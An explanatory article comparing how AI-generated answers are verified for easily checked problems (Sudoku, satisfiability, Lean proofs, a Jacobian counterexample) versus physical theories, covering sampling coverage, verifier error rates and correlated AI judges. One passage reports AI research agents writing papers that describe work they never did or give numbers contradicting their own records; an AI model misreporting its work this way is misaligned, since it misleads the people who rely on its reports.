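# Verifying scientific theories produced by AI, compared with problems whose answers are easy to check

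## What it means to check an answer, and what a physical theory claims

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can propose answers to scientific and mathematical questions much faster than people can check them. This hardly matters when a computer can tell a right answer from a wrong one almost at once, as it can for some puzzles, but nobody has such a test for other questions, including whether a new theory of physics is true.

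A Sudoku solution is easy to check. The solver has to fill a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, every column and each of nine square boxes holds the digits 1 to 9, which can take an evening. Anyone can then tell for certain whether the filled-in grid is correct in a minute or so, by looking over the 27 groups of nine digits and comparing the grid with the printed clues.

Einstein's *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* introduced special relativity in *Annalen der Physik* on 26 September 1905. A careful reader could have checked the algebra that autumn and found that the conclusions followed from the assumptions. But one conclusion was that moving clocks run slow, and no one in 1905 had a way to confirm that they do.

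### Generators, candidates and verifiers

A *generator* is a system, usually an AI model, that proposes answers. A *candidate* is a proposed answer or theory that nobody has yet accepted or rejected. A *verifier* is a procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate. An *automatic verifier* runs on a computer using little computation, with no human judgement and no new measurement.

In November 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic released a proof of a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain polynomials are to compute, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains. The generator was an AI, the candidate was the proof, and the automatic verifier was Lean, a program that checks every step of a formally written proof.

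A verifier can accept a wrong candidate or reject a right one. The Sudoku check, done carefully, makes neither error. Software tests are less reliable. If the tests leave out some input, a program that fails only on that input will pass. A grading script that compares typed answers with "0.5" character by character will mark "1/2" as wrong. If a verifier rejects a right answer, a generator that keeps running may produce it again, but accepting a wrong answer ends the search.

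### NP, or what "easy to check" means exactly

Computer scientists have a precise definition of an answer that is easy to check. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short *certificate*, a piece of information that lets a computer confirm the answer in polynomial time. "Polynomial time" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists usually contrast this with exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ.

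The standard example is satisfiability. The input is a list of clauses built from variables that can each be true or false, and the question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Cook's *The P versus NP Problem* (2022), the official statement of one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize problems, contains a small instance with four variables:

1. P or Q or R
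2. (not P) or Q or (not R)
3. P or (not Q) or S
4. (not P) or (not R) or (not S)

Cook's certificate sets P and Q to true, and R and S to false. Clauses 1 and 3 hold because P is true, clause 2 because Q is true, and clause 4 because R is false. These four checks establish that the answer is "yes". If all four variables were true instead, the first three clauses would hold but the fourth would fail, so the same procedure would reject that assignment.

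In Cook's formal definition, a problem belongs to NP if there is a polynomial-time checking relation R(w, y) and a fixed power k such that

w is a "yes" instance ⇔ there is some y, of length at most |w|ᵏ, for which R(w, y) holds.

Here w is the list of clauses, |w| is its length, and y is the assignment of true or false to each variable. The definition covers inputs of every size, so strictly speaking it applies to Sudoku on grids of any size, not to a single puzzle.

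It also guarantees a certificate only when the answer is "yes". Take the eight clauses that can be made from three variables by including each variable either as it is or negated. Each clause rules out exactly one of the eight possible assignments, so no assignment satisfies them all. One can show this by checking all eight assignments, but the number of assignments doubles with every added variable, and nobody knows a kind of short certificate that would work for every unsatisfiable list. Most theorists think there is none. For some other problems in NP, a "no" does have a short certificate. For example, the factorisation 91 = 7 × 13, with both factors prime, shows that 91 has no divisor greater than 1 and smaller than 7.

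An answer that is easy to check can still be hard to find. Cook's instance has only 16 assignments, and nine of them work, so guessing is good enough. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ assignments. A computer trying a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to get through them, and a million such computers running in parallel would still need 40 million. Cleverer algorithms do much better than trying everything, but every known one still takes exponential time on the worst cases. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives a more everyday example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), which is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a list of 300 names by looking up only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

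The P versus NP question is whether such a method exists. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can *solve* in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. Fortnow wrote on 3 December 2026 that people should not expect AI to settle the question soon. A week earlier, Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, had written that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". His remark is quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026), a reposted Axios story.

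Every problem in P is also in NP, since a verifier can ignore the certificate and work out the answer itself. Knowing that a problem is in NP therefore reveals little about how hard it is, though people commonly assume otherwise. A 2006 letter in American Scientist corrected an article about Sudoku on this point. NP membership does mean that a correct "yes" answer can be recognised from its certificate, but the generator still has to come up with that answer.

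### From puzzles to theories

If P equaled NP and there were a practical algorithm to go with it, computers could find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one, because checking a formal proof is easy. Cook thought that something similar might hold for designing aircraft wings, composing music and creating physical theories, depending on how far one can find "an efficient algorithm for recognizing a good result". For physical theories, the difficulty is finding such an algorithm, because even a perfect search method needs a test for its results.

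The logician Kurt Gödel noticed a related gap in 1956. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* quotes a letter in which Gödel imagined a machine that finds proofs quickly. Gödel wrote that such a machine could completely replace the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions. In a footnote he made an exception for "the postulation of axioms", which is the kind of step Einstein took in 1905.

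A physical theory, for present purposes, is a set of general statements from which predictions follow for an unlimited number of cases, most of which nobody has observed or ever will. Special relativity rests on two such statements, which Einstein called postulates. In plain words:

- The laws of physics are the same for everyone who moves at a constant speed in a straight line. No experiment inside a smoothly moving, windowless train can reveal that the train is moving.
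- Light travels through empty space at one fixed speed, c, about 300,000 kilometres a second, however fast its source is moving.

The first relevant consequence is time dilation, which means that a moving clock runs slow. A textbook argument, simpler than Einstein's own, shows why. It uses a clock made of two facing mirrors a distance L apart, with a pulse of light bouncing between them. When the clock is at rest, a round trip takes 2L/c. If the clock moves past at speed v, at right angles to the line between the mirrors, an observer on the ground sees the light follow a slanted, longer path. By the second postulate the light still travels at c, so the round trip takes longer, 2L/c divided by √(1 − v²/c²). (The distance between the mirrors is still L because, as Einstein showed, motion doesn't change lengths at right angles to it.) The first postulate extends the result to every other clock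 moving with the mirrors. If a watch didn't slow down along with them, someone travelling with both could compare the two and discover that they were moving. At 60% of the speed of light the square root is 0.8, so the moving clock advances 48 minutes while clocks on the ground advance an hour.

The second consequence is a limiting speed. Suppose a ship travels at 60% of the speed of light, c, and fires a probe forward at 60% of c relative to itself. In Einstein's theory, two speeds v and w in the same direction combine to (v + w)/(1 + vw/c²), so the probe travels at about 88% of c, rather than the 120% given by ordinary addition. Any two speeds below c combine to another speed below c. Einstein also calculated that accelerating an electron to the speed of light would take infinite energy, and extended the result to all matter.

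These statements cover every clock and every lump of matter, including ones that nobody has built or found. A finite proof can still settle a claim about unlimited cases, such as a theorem about all whole numbers, because the axioms are given and the only question is what follows from them. A computer can likewise check that the postulates of special relativity imply that moving clocks run slow, but it cannot check the postulates themselves, because they are claims about the world. A complete certificate that a theory is true would have to include the results of measurements that nobody has made. Refuting a theory looks easier, since one failed prediction is enough in principle, provided the measurement was right.

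In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. His criteria for easy verification include being able to check an answer within seconds and to check many answers at once. But he points out that many scientific hypotheses are harder to verify than to propose. For example, a diet of only bison and broccoli takes a moment to propose but would take years to test on a general population.

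"Is this theory right?" is really three questions, and Einstein's paper has something on each of them.

1. **Is it consistent?** The theory must not contradict itself, or other theories that one takes as given. Einstein admitted that his two postulates looked irreconcilable. To show that they were compatible, he took a flash of light spreading out as a sphere at speed c for one observer, and calculated that it is also a sphere spreading at speed c for an observer in motion. This took pencil and paper only.

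2. **Does it fit the data we have?** Einstein cited the failed attempts to detect the Earth's motion through the "light medium", the substance that was supposed to carry light waves. He also derived the pressure that light exerts on a mirror, and noted that to a first approximation his result agreed with experiment. It agreed with other theories as well, so this particular success gave no reason to prefer his.

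3. **Will it fit data we do not have?** The paper ends with three relations for the motion of fast electrons, which Einstein offered as accessible to experiment, with no measurements beside them. An earlier passage predicts that a clock at the equator, carried round by the Earth's rotation, must run slightly slower than an identical one at a pole. The difference comes to about a ten-millionth of a second a day, far too small for any clock of 1905. Physicists later worked out that gravity, which the 1905 theory leaves out, cancels the effect for clocks at sea level. The prediction followed correctly from the postulates and contradicted nothing then known, and as Einstein stated it, it was wrong.

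## Why parallel search works when answers can be checked automatically

A generator that is right once in a thousand attempts can still be worth running if a computer can check each attempt, because the computer discards the failures and the user sees only the success.

### The chance that at least one candidate is right

Suppose a generator produces N candidates for one problem, independently of one another, and each has the same probability p of being correct. A single candidate is wrong with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so all N are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. In every other case at least one is right:

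chance of at least one correct candidate = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.001 the formula gives these values:

| Candidates (N) | Chance that at least one is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

A thousand attempts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being correct, have about a 63% chance of producing at least one correct candidate. They produce one on average, but some batches contain two or three, and more than a third contain none. If each of N attempts has a small chance p of being correct, the chance of at least one correct candidate is very close to 1 − e^(−Np), which depends only on the product of N and p. A generator with half the success rate therefore needs twice as many samples for the same chance. A 99% chance takes about 4.6/p samples.

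*Coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one of N sampled candidates is correct. It is the average of the formula over a set of problems, and p can vary enormously between them. If half the problems in a test have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0.0001, a single attempt succeeds about 5% of the time. A hundred samples would cover only about half the problems, including nearly all the easier ones and about 1% of the harder ones, whereas they would cover 99.4% if every problem had p = 0.05. Covering the remaining harder problems would take tens of thousands of samples. If a model misunderstands a problem in the same way nearly every time, p for that problem is close to zero, and no practical number of samples is likely to include a correct answer.

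### Dividing the work among machines

This kind of search can be split almost perfectly across many machines. Each machine gets the same problem, draws its own candidates and runs the verifier on them independently. The first machine to find a candidate that passes sends out one message, and the rest stop. A thousand machines making five attempts each have the same 99.3% chance of success as one machine making 5,000, and they finish in about a thousandth of the time. Most large computing jobs are harder to split. In a weather simulation, for instance, machines that handle neighbouring regions have to exchange results at every time step.

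The message that ends the search depends on the verifier. Without one, the thousand machines produce 5,000 candidates, about five of them right, and somebody has to work out which. If the candidates were physical theories and a physicist needed a day to check each one, checking them all would take nearly 14 years. Each check also has to take little compute, because the verifier runs on every attempt, including the failures, and a search needs 1/p attempts on average.

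Adding machines can't make up for a generator that guesses blindly. If a satisfiability problem has 300 true-or-false variables and exactly one assignment satisfies every clause, a random guess is right with probability 2⁻³⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹. A billion machines, each checking a billion guesses a second since the Big Bang, would have had a chance of about 2 in 10⁵⁵ of finding the answer. Each extra variable would double the number of machines needed to keep the same chance.

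Improving the generator helps far more. If it set each variable correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it would get all 300 right with probability 0.9³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is still too low for most purposes. At 0.99 per variable, that probability rises to about 5%, and fewer than a hundred samples give a 99% chance that at least one is fully correct. Parallel search works when the generator already makes good guesses and the verifier can pick out the best of them.

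### Ten thousand answers to each problem

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how coverage grows in practice. The models it tested are weak by today's standards, but the experiment clearly shows the difference between producing a right answer and recognising it.

They used five sets of tasks. The first two each contained 128 mathematics word problems, one set from the grade-school collection GSM8K and the other from the harder MATH. The third contained 130 MATH problems restated in Lean. The fourth contained programming-competition problems from CodeContests, and the fifth, SWE-bench Lite, contained real bug reports and requests from software projects. Two Llama 3 models generated 10,000 independent answers to every problem in the first four sets. On SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt involves many steps, a DeepSeek model made 250 attempts per problem.

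The researchers could use one large batch of samples to estimate coverage for any smaller number. Suppose C of a problem's N answers are correct. If one draws k of them at random, the chance that all k are wrong is the number of ways to choose k from the N − C wrong answers, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all N. Subtracting this from 1 and averaging over the problems gives the coverage at k samples. For example, if 10 of 10,000 answers are correct, a random draw of 1,000 has a 65% chance of including at least one correct answer.

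| Generator | Tasks | Coverage with 1 sample | Coverage with many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |
| Eight Pythia models | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000 samples) |

With repeated attempts, the weaker DeepSeek model overtook the best system of the time, which solved 43% of SWE-bench Lite in a single attempt. Repeated attempts could also cost less. Five DeepSeek attempts per problem solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per problem by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. But the Pythia models solved none of the programming problems even with 10,000 attempts at each, probably because they had seen too little code in training, as Brown and colleagues suspected.

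Pythia-160M's 57% coverage on MATH probably overstates its ability. A problem counted as solved if any sample had the right final answer, regardless of the reasoning, and a tiny model that makes 10,000 guesses at a short answer will sometimes be lucky. The researchers read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers and found more than 90% of it sound, but those answers came from a much better model working on the easier GSM8K problems.

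Lean can identify a correct proof automatically, and software tests can do nearly the same for programs, though they sometimes pass wrong ones. The word problems had no such verifier. Brown and colleagues could compute coverage only because they had the answer key, which a user with a new problem would lack. So they also tried three ways of choosing an answer without the key: taking the most common answer, taking the answer scored highest by a reward model (a language model trained to rate responses), and taking a vote in which each response is weighted by its score.

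With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the selection method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%. The 10,000 samples included a correct answer to 126 of the 128 problems, but the method picked a correct answer for only 53. Voting levels off because, if the right answer turns up in 1% of samples and some wrong answer in 5%, drawing more samples only makes the wrong answer more certain to win.

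In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) found that accuracy levelled off even earlier. Across 185 collections of answers where a score was used to choose the answer, the median accuracy curve came within 1/32 (about three percentage points) of its best value by the tenth sample.

Many tasks are harder to check than a Lean proof but easier to check than an essay. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents, models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, on questions that require long web searches, such as identifying a 1992 video game from clues about the other games in its series. One model, GLM-4.5, made about 75 tool calls to find an answer and about 18 to check one. Its coverage rose from 16% with one attempt to 67% with 32. Voting among eight attempts gave 35.7% accuracy,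 and voting among 32 raised this to 40.8% but took about 560 extra calls. When a second copy of the model checked the original eight answers instead, accuracy reached 45% with only about 100 extra calls. The checker was a language model and could be wrong, so it was not an automatic verifier, but checking still improved accuracy more than additional attempts did, and with less computing.

By 2026 AI companies were combining generators with verifiers in research mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an internal model, with Lean proofs for some of them (黄, 2026, *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点*). Someone still has to read the other manuscripts to check their arguments.

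### A counterexample that takes minutes to check

The three-variable version of the Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to turn three numbers (x, y, z) into three new ones (u, v, w). Such a map's *Jacobian determinant* at a point is the factor by which it multiplies small volumes near that point, with a minus sign if it also produces a mirror image. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map sends nearby points to different places, so it can be undone locally. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map can be undone everywhere.

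On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample on X in what Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes as a very casual post. He had found it with the company's model Claude Fable 5, after another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, prompted the question. This is the whole map:

u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

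w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Checking it takes two calculations, one of which is the determinant. A computer differentiates u, v and w with respect to x, y and z, arranges the nine results in a three-by-three grid, and multiplies out the determinant. Every term that contains x, y or z cancels, which leaves −2. One can do this by hand at the origin, where only three of the nine derivatives are nonzero: u changes at rate 1 with z, v at rate 1 with y, and w at rate 2 with x. But the conjecture is about maps whose determinant is the same at every point, so the full algebra is necessary. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short Mathematica code for the check.

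The other calculation shows that the map can't be undone. The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0), as one sees by setting x and y to zero. Now try (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and

u = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

v = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

w = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Two different points give the same result, so the starting point can't be identified from the result alone. A third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), also gives that result, though two are enough to refute the conjecture.

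A Lean check appeared on the day of the announcement. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently checked the map in Isabelle, another *proof assistant*.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao estimated how hard it would be to find the map by brute force. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so the map's three polynomials have at most 360 to adjust. The determinant could have degree as high as 18, and making it constant would then require those coefficients to satisfy 1,329 equations (Tao's post has 1,299, an arithmetic slip). Tao concluded that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to succeed.

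Mathematicians have since found a reason the map works. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can be the linear polynomial while the other two form the quadratic, so three different pairs give the same product. Multiplying one polynomial by a number and dividing the other by it also leaves the product unchanged. Setting the resultant, a quantity that is zero when the two polynomials share a root, equal to 1 removes that freedom. A small change to a pair then always changes the product, so the multiplication can be undone locally but not globally. The counterexample is a three-dimensional slice of this operation. On What's new, Tao still described part of the construction as a miracle, because the slice has the same structure as ordinary three-dimensional space and he had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation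 for that.

Nobody needed this explanation to accept the result. The conjecture made a claim about infinitely many maps, and one map with two points was enough to disprove it. The two-variable version remains open, and failing to find a counterexample would not prove it true, however long the search ran.

### Using the verifier as a reward

A verifier can also improve the generator by supplying the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes a model more likely to repeat what scored well. In a common version, the model writes perhaps 16 attempts at a problem, and the verifier scores each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then subtracts the group's average from each score. If two attempts are right, the average is 0.125, so the difference is 0.875 for the right attempts and −0.125 for the wrong ones. The program adjusts the model's parameters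 in proportion to these differences, making the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less so.

Parallel search only requires that a computer can check whether a solution is correct, so nobody has to write out a model solution. As Zeng and colleagues point out, a reliable reward is easy to build when answers are easy to verify.

Training of this kind raises p. Going from p = 0.001 to p = 0.1 cuts the number of samples needed for a 99% chance of success from about 4,600 to 44. But the training works only if the generator already succeeds occasionally. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. By the sampling formula, this happens more than 98% of the time at p = 0.001 and less than 19% of the time at p = 0.1.

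Wei built his "verifier's law" on this link between checking and training. Besides his prediction that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify, it holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that make a task suitable:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at once.
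4. The result of the check closely tracks the solution's real quality.
5. The check can rank solutions, so that one can tell a better attempt from a worse one.

One of Wei's examples, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1, meets all five. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions and scores them automatically, can measure any arrangement and keep whatever makes the outer hexagon smaller. The Jacobian problem has no such graded score, since a map either refutes the conjecture or doesn't. Wei notes that averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems produces a graded score. That helps to train a model on a large collection of problems, but it can't show which failed attempts at a single open question came closer to the answer.

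People can also make a task easier to check by preparing for it. An answer key makes a mathematics competition trivial to mark, and a good set of tests makes a program almost as easy to check. For a new physical theory, the corresponding preparation would be to measure what it predicts.

### How well the law holds up

Wei supports the law by observing that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers tend to build benchmarks from tasks that a computer can grade, and success on those tasks can't show that AI does worse on others. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues criticise this preference for gradable tasks in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, and argue that it can make AI look more or less capable than it is in use.

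The law also depends heavily on the word "solvable". Proposed solutions to large satisfiability problems are easy to check, but if P and NP differ, no amount of training will produce a generator that solves every such problem in polynomial time. A defender of the law could call any problem that AI fails to solve unsolvable, which would make the law impossible to refute. Wei is more definite when he predicts that within the next few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

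Direct evidence supports the other half of the law, that AI does worse where checking is hard. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks, though they expect AI to keep improving quickly. Their main evidence on open-ended tasks is a study that two of them helped to run.

That study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. One question was about controlling a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was about detecting failures in a type of neural network. For each, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agent's work as they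 would a conference submission. They gave one of the agent's papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agent did all the engineering without help. It also proposed research directions close to the ones the human authors had taken, but dismissed them based on small or artificial datasets. It gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course after that, and finished with more than half its model budget unspent.

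Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some outside experts thought tighter constraints in the software around the model would fix part of the problem, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), an article republished from Nature's publisher. Kirgis and colleagues had repeated one of the two tasks with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own software, and seen nearly all the same failures.

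A larger test in other sciences had much the same result. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers in fields that included plasma physics and quantum computing. Scientists at US national laboratories had set the research directions and the conditions for an acceptable paper. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records.

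A numerical score doesn't guarantee success either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Anyone can measure how much a technique improves a model, yet the best agents achieved only 15% of the human gain. This result fits Wei's conditions better than it fits the looser idea that AI will master whatever people can measure, because testing a technique means training a model with it, which takes much longer than a few seconds. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing on their experiments.

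OpenAI's figures for its own agents suggest that ease of checking isn't the only thing that matters. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved watching over a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models. Engineers can test such code for speed and correctness, so the law alone would hardly predict that the agents would do so much worse at writing it.

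It is less clear whether skill that a model gains on checkable tasks carries over to other work. None of these studies tested this directly by comparing two models that differ only in whether they were trained on verifiable rewards, so their evidence is indirect. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study applied their engineering skill to an open-ended project without trouble, and one of their papers scored 3 out of 4 for originality, but they were much worse at judging which results were worth pursuing. Kapoor and Narayanan report in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that some of their co-authors blame a lack of creativity for this, while others think the agents became locked into early conclusions and couldn't make use of criticism.

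As instructed, the agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers. Over dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The reviewers were right to reject these drafts, but they never saw a good one, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised one.

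## What happens to parallel search when the verifier makes mistakes

Most verifiers sometimes accept a wrong candidate. When correct candidates are rare, even a small error rate makes nearly all the accepted candidates wrong, and drawing more samples doesn't help.

### How many accepted candidates are right

As before, p is the chance that a candidate is right. Let t be the chance that the verifier accepts a right candidate, and let f be the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. The verifier meets and accepts a right candidate with probability pt, and a wrong one with probability (1 − p)f. *Precision* is the share of accepted candidates that are right, so by Bayes' rule

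precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 is right, and that the verifier accepts 95% of right candidates and 1% of wrong ones. Most people would call that a good verifier. This is what it does with a million candidates:

| | Candidates | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 100 | 95 |
| Wrong | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 0.94% of the accepted candidates are right. The share would be the same with ten million candidates, which would yield 950 right ones among 100,940 accepted. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that precision doesn't depend on the number of samples. It does depend on p, so a weaker generator gives lower precision with the same verifier.

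Someone who wants a single answer might take the first candidate that passes. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) shows that the chance of ending up with a right answer is then the precision multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all. In the example, that chance stops rising after a few hundred samples:

| Samples | Right answer, perfect verifier | Right answer, this verifier |
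|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.60% |
| 500 | 4.9% | 0.94% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.94% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% | 0.94% |

For half the accepted candidates to be right, f would have to fall to about one in 10,500, which is close to the rate at which the generator produces right candidates. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) call the consequence a contamination trap. As a search uses up the easy discoveries, the chance that a candidate is both new and right keeps falling, and the tolerable false positive rate falls in proportion. If no more than a tenth of the accepted candidates may be wrong, then by their formula the verifier in the example can accept only about one in 95,000 wrong candidates. A proof assistant can meet such a standard, but a verifier with a fixed error rate eventually accepts more errors than discoveries. If the generator is then trained on the accepted candidates, it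 can learn to repeat the errors.

### Adding a second check

One remedy is to check the surviving candidates again. Before any check, the odds that a candidate in the example is right are 1 to 9,999. Passing the verifier multiplies those odds by t/f, which is 95, and brings them to about 1 to 105. Passing a second check of the same quality multiplies them by 95 again if its errors are independent of the first check's. About 90 right candidates and 100 wrong ones then remain out of the million, so precision is 47%. A third independent check would raise it to 99%.

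The benefit of a second check depends almost entirely on whether its errors are independent of the first's. If the second check makes mostly the same mistakes, passing 90% of the wrong candidates that got past the first, precision rises only from 0.94% to 1.04%, even if it also passes every right one.

Language models that act as judges are far from independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave judges pairs of responses with known labels and recorded which pairs each judge got wrong. The average correlation between the errors of ten judges was 0.21, where 0 would mean no linear relation and 1 that the judges always failed on the same pairs. For n judges with average correlation ρ, a standard approximation gives

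effective number of independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges therefore supply about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent ones. As n grows the formula approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five. (The figure measures how much information the votes contain. It doesn't predict how often a majority is right.)

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right on 91–93% of the pairs. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found the same pattern, though nobody has established what causes the shared errors. It also found more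 shared errors among models from the same developer, whereas Hossain and colleagues saw little difference between judges from the same company and judges from different ones.

Whether extra judges help depends on the subject. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight AI judges on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, and a third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The ratio of right-answer to wrong-answer acceptance, t/f, hardly changed, so the extra calls did not help. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less. Nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and the share of questions answered correctly rose by 4.8 percentage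 points with 64 candidates per question.

The benefit of checking also depends on which model does it. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared models as solvers and as checkers on nine sets of tasks. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checks by a different model family, and the gain shrank as solver and checker became more alike. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes a method for AI-assisted economic theory, gives the example of a flawed lemma that goes unnoticed because the proposing model and the checking model both accept it. In physics, too, models that learned from the same textbooks are likely to share whatever mistakes those textbooks contain.

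### Programs that pass their tests and are still wrong

The best-known measurements of an imperfect verifier come from software. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used two collections of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the few tests that come with each exercise as the verifier, and counted a program as correct if it also passed extended versions with many more tests, which other researchers had written.

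One exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program found them but also cut off everything after the decimal point, turning 2.5 into 2. The program passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to be wrong. For many of these models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy in a single attempt. Resampling can't raise that share, so it could never bring those models up to GPT-4o's accuracy, even with unlimited computing.

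Precision also fell as the number of attempts rose, even though each attempt is independent of the last, because some exercises are easy and others are hard. In the researchers' mathematical model, which uses figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of exercises are easy and Llama gets them right 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it gets them right 13% of the time. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program that passes on the first attempt is therefore right 84% of the time. If the first attempt fails the tests, the exercise is probably a hard one, so a program that passes on the second attempt is right only 58% of the time. If the second attempt also fails, a program that passes on the third is right 42% of the time.

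How many attempts are worth making then depends on the harm that a wrong program does. Count the benefit of a right program as 1 and the cost of a wrong one as c. Another attempt pays only if a program that passes is right with probability above c/(1 + c):

- At c = 1 the bar is 50%, so two attempts are worthwhile and a third is not.
- At c = 4 it is 80%, which allows one attempt.
- At c = 10 it is 91%, and the best number of attempts is zero.

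At a cost ratio of 10, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of samples was zero for almost every model they considered. They also ran the experiment directly, with up to 200 samples per exercise. At a ratio of 4, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even though they counted computing as free. They did not try to establish which ratio applies in practice. The ratio would presumably be high for a theory that a laboratory would spend years testing once it was accepted.

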